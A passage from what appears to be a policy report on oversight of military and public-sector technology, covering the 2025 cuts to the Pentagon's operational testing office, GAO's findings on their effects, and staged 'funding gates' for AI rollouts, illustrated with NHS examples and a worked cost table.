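Congress went further with weapons in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Department of Defense. The armed services had been testing the weapons they wanted to buy, and legislators doubted that the tests were realistic or that the services were telling them about the bad results.

The services still run the tests, and the office oversees them. It also sends lawmakers an annual report on the progress and problems of major weapons programmes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The office assesses whether a weapon will work in combat, which is harder to establish than whether it meets its technical specification. For example, software that identifies enemy vehicles might pass a laboratory test on clear photographs but then fail in smoke or mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

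This arrangement protects the decisions about selection and reporting, because the office can object to an easy test and its reports go to people outside the department. It does not protect the third decision, framing, because the military still decides what it wants a weapon to do. It also adds delay, since realistic trials are slow to arrange and a bad result may mean redesigning the weapon.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. He said that redundant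 work not required by law was affecting the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems" in his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Some duplication is likely when one body tests and another checks the tests. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO, Congress's auditor, found more serious effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's staff reported that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know, and thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults.

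| | Before the cuts | Just after | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Posts in cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO gives several reasons for the drop. The average number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from about three before the cuts to nearly six just afterwards, and was just under four by January 2026.

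GAO did not examine AI separately, but the cuts probably matter for military AI. The law guarantees the office's oversight only for programmes that exceed certain cost thresholds or that the director or defence secretary designates. Software that sorts drone footage costs far less than a fighter jet, so it might be covered only if designated, and a heavy workload gives the director a reason not to designate it. Staff also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier. That route is likely to appeal to buyers of software that changes every few months. Each major update may also need a new test, which would add to the smaller office's work.

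Congress had protected the office's existence and main duties in law, but the defence secretary could still remove two-thirds of its civilian posts with a memo. The office's link to Congress helped afterwards, because senators asked GAO to investigate and the damage became public. GAO asked whether the director needs more authority over staffing, and whether the law should require oversight of middle-tier programmes. Unlike the office, the UK AI Security Institute has no statute behind it. A government that copied the office's model for AI would do well to put a minimum budget in the statute too.

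### Money that waits for results

A funding gate divides a programme's money into stages and makes later payments depend on what happened in earlier stages. It addresses the problem Tirole described, in which finishing a project becomes the sensible choice once a body has paid for most of it.

Suppose a national rollout of an AI tool costs £10 million. The tool brings £15 million of benefits if it works and does £5 million of harm if it doesn't. With a gate, the programme first spends £2 million on a trial in a few hospitals, and spends the other £8 million only if the tool works there. For simplicity, the trial is always accurate and does no harm, and a year's delay loses £3 million of the benefits.

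| Chance that the tool works | Average gain, all at once | With a gate, no delay | With a gate and a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −£3.0 million | £2.2 million | £0.4 million |
| 90% | £3.0 million | £4.3 million | £1.6 million |

The gate is worth a year's delay when people are unsure whether the tool will work, but not when they already have good reason to expect that it will. Much of the disagreement over slowing a rollout is about which row of the table a product belongs in.

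The NHS's Global Digital Exemplar programme used gates tied to hospitals' progress. Cresswell and Williams present these gates as an attempt to learn from the shortcomings of the National Programme for IT, but they did not measure how much the gates helped. They also found that targets could distort the work. Hospitals followed an international scale of digital maturity, and one clinical leader said that pursuing it had "hindered us in our development" and delayed more useful projects. Another wanted a separate evaluation of benefits, with enough time for them to appear, instead of a check against milestones.

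Those gates rewarded progress in installing technology, so they would not have protected safety findings. A hospital that paused a system to investigate an error could have missed its milestone and lost money. A safety gate would have to use a different measure, such as the number of missed diagnoses before and after the hospital started using the tool.

Many existing approval rules require only that a plan exists. Since 2024 the Cabinet Office has required teams to provide an evaluation plan, or explain why they do not intend to evaluate, before its investment committee approves spending (Cabinet Office, 2026). In Canada, according to *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI* (King, 2024), a department's head of evaluation must confirm that a proposal has good evidence behind it or a plan to collect some. King, a researcher at the think tank Reform, wants Britain to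 go further and make new funding depend on departments publishing evaluations of their existing pilots.

Making continued funding depend on results can work. The Evaluation Task Force says that evaluations from a £37.5 million fund for employment schemes led the government to extend promising pilots and stop paying for others with little evidence of success. The Task Force helped to run the fund, so this is not an independent account.

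A results gate protects project selection because it lets a programme drop a product after a bad test. It can also improve framing if the programme has to write down beforehand what result would stop the rollout. But it may make reporting worse, because a hospital that will lose £700,000 if it reports too many errors has a strong reason to record fewer. The programme can reduce this risk by paying the hospital for complete data, whether the results are good or bad, and having an outside team decide whether the rollout continues.

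The simplest way to get around a gate is to set a pass mark that every product will meet. Ministers can also promise the next payment before anyone has checked the results, or despite them, as they did with the second round of funding for chest X-ray AI.
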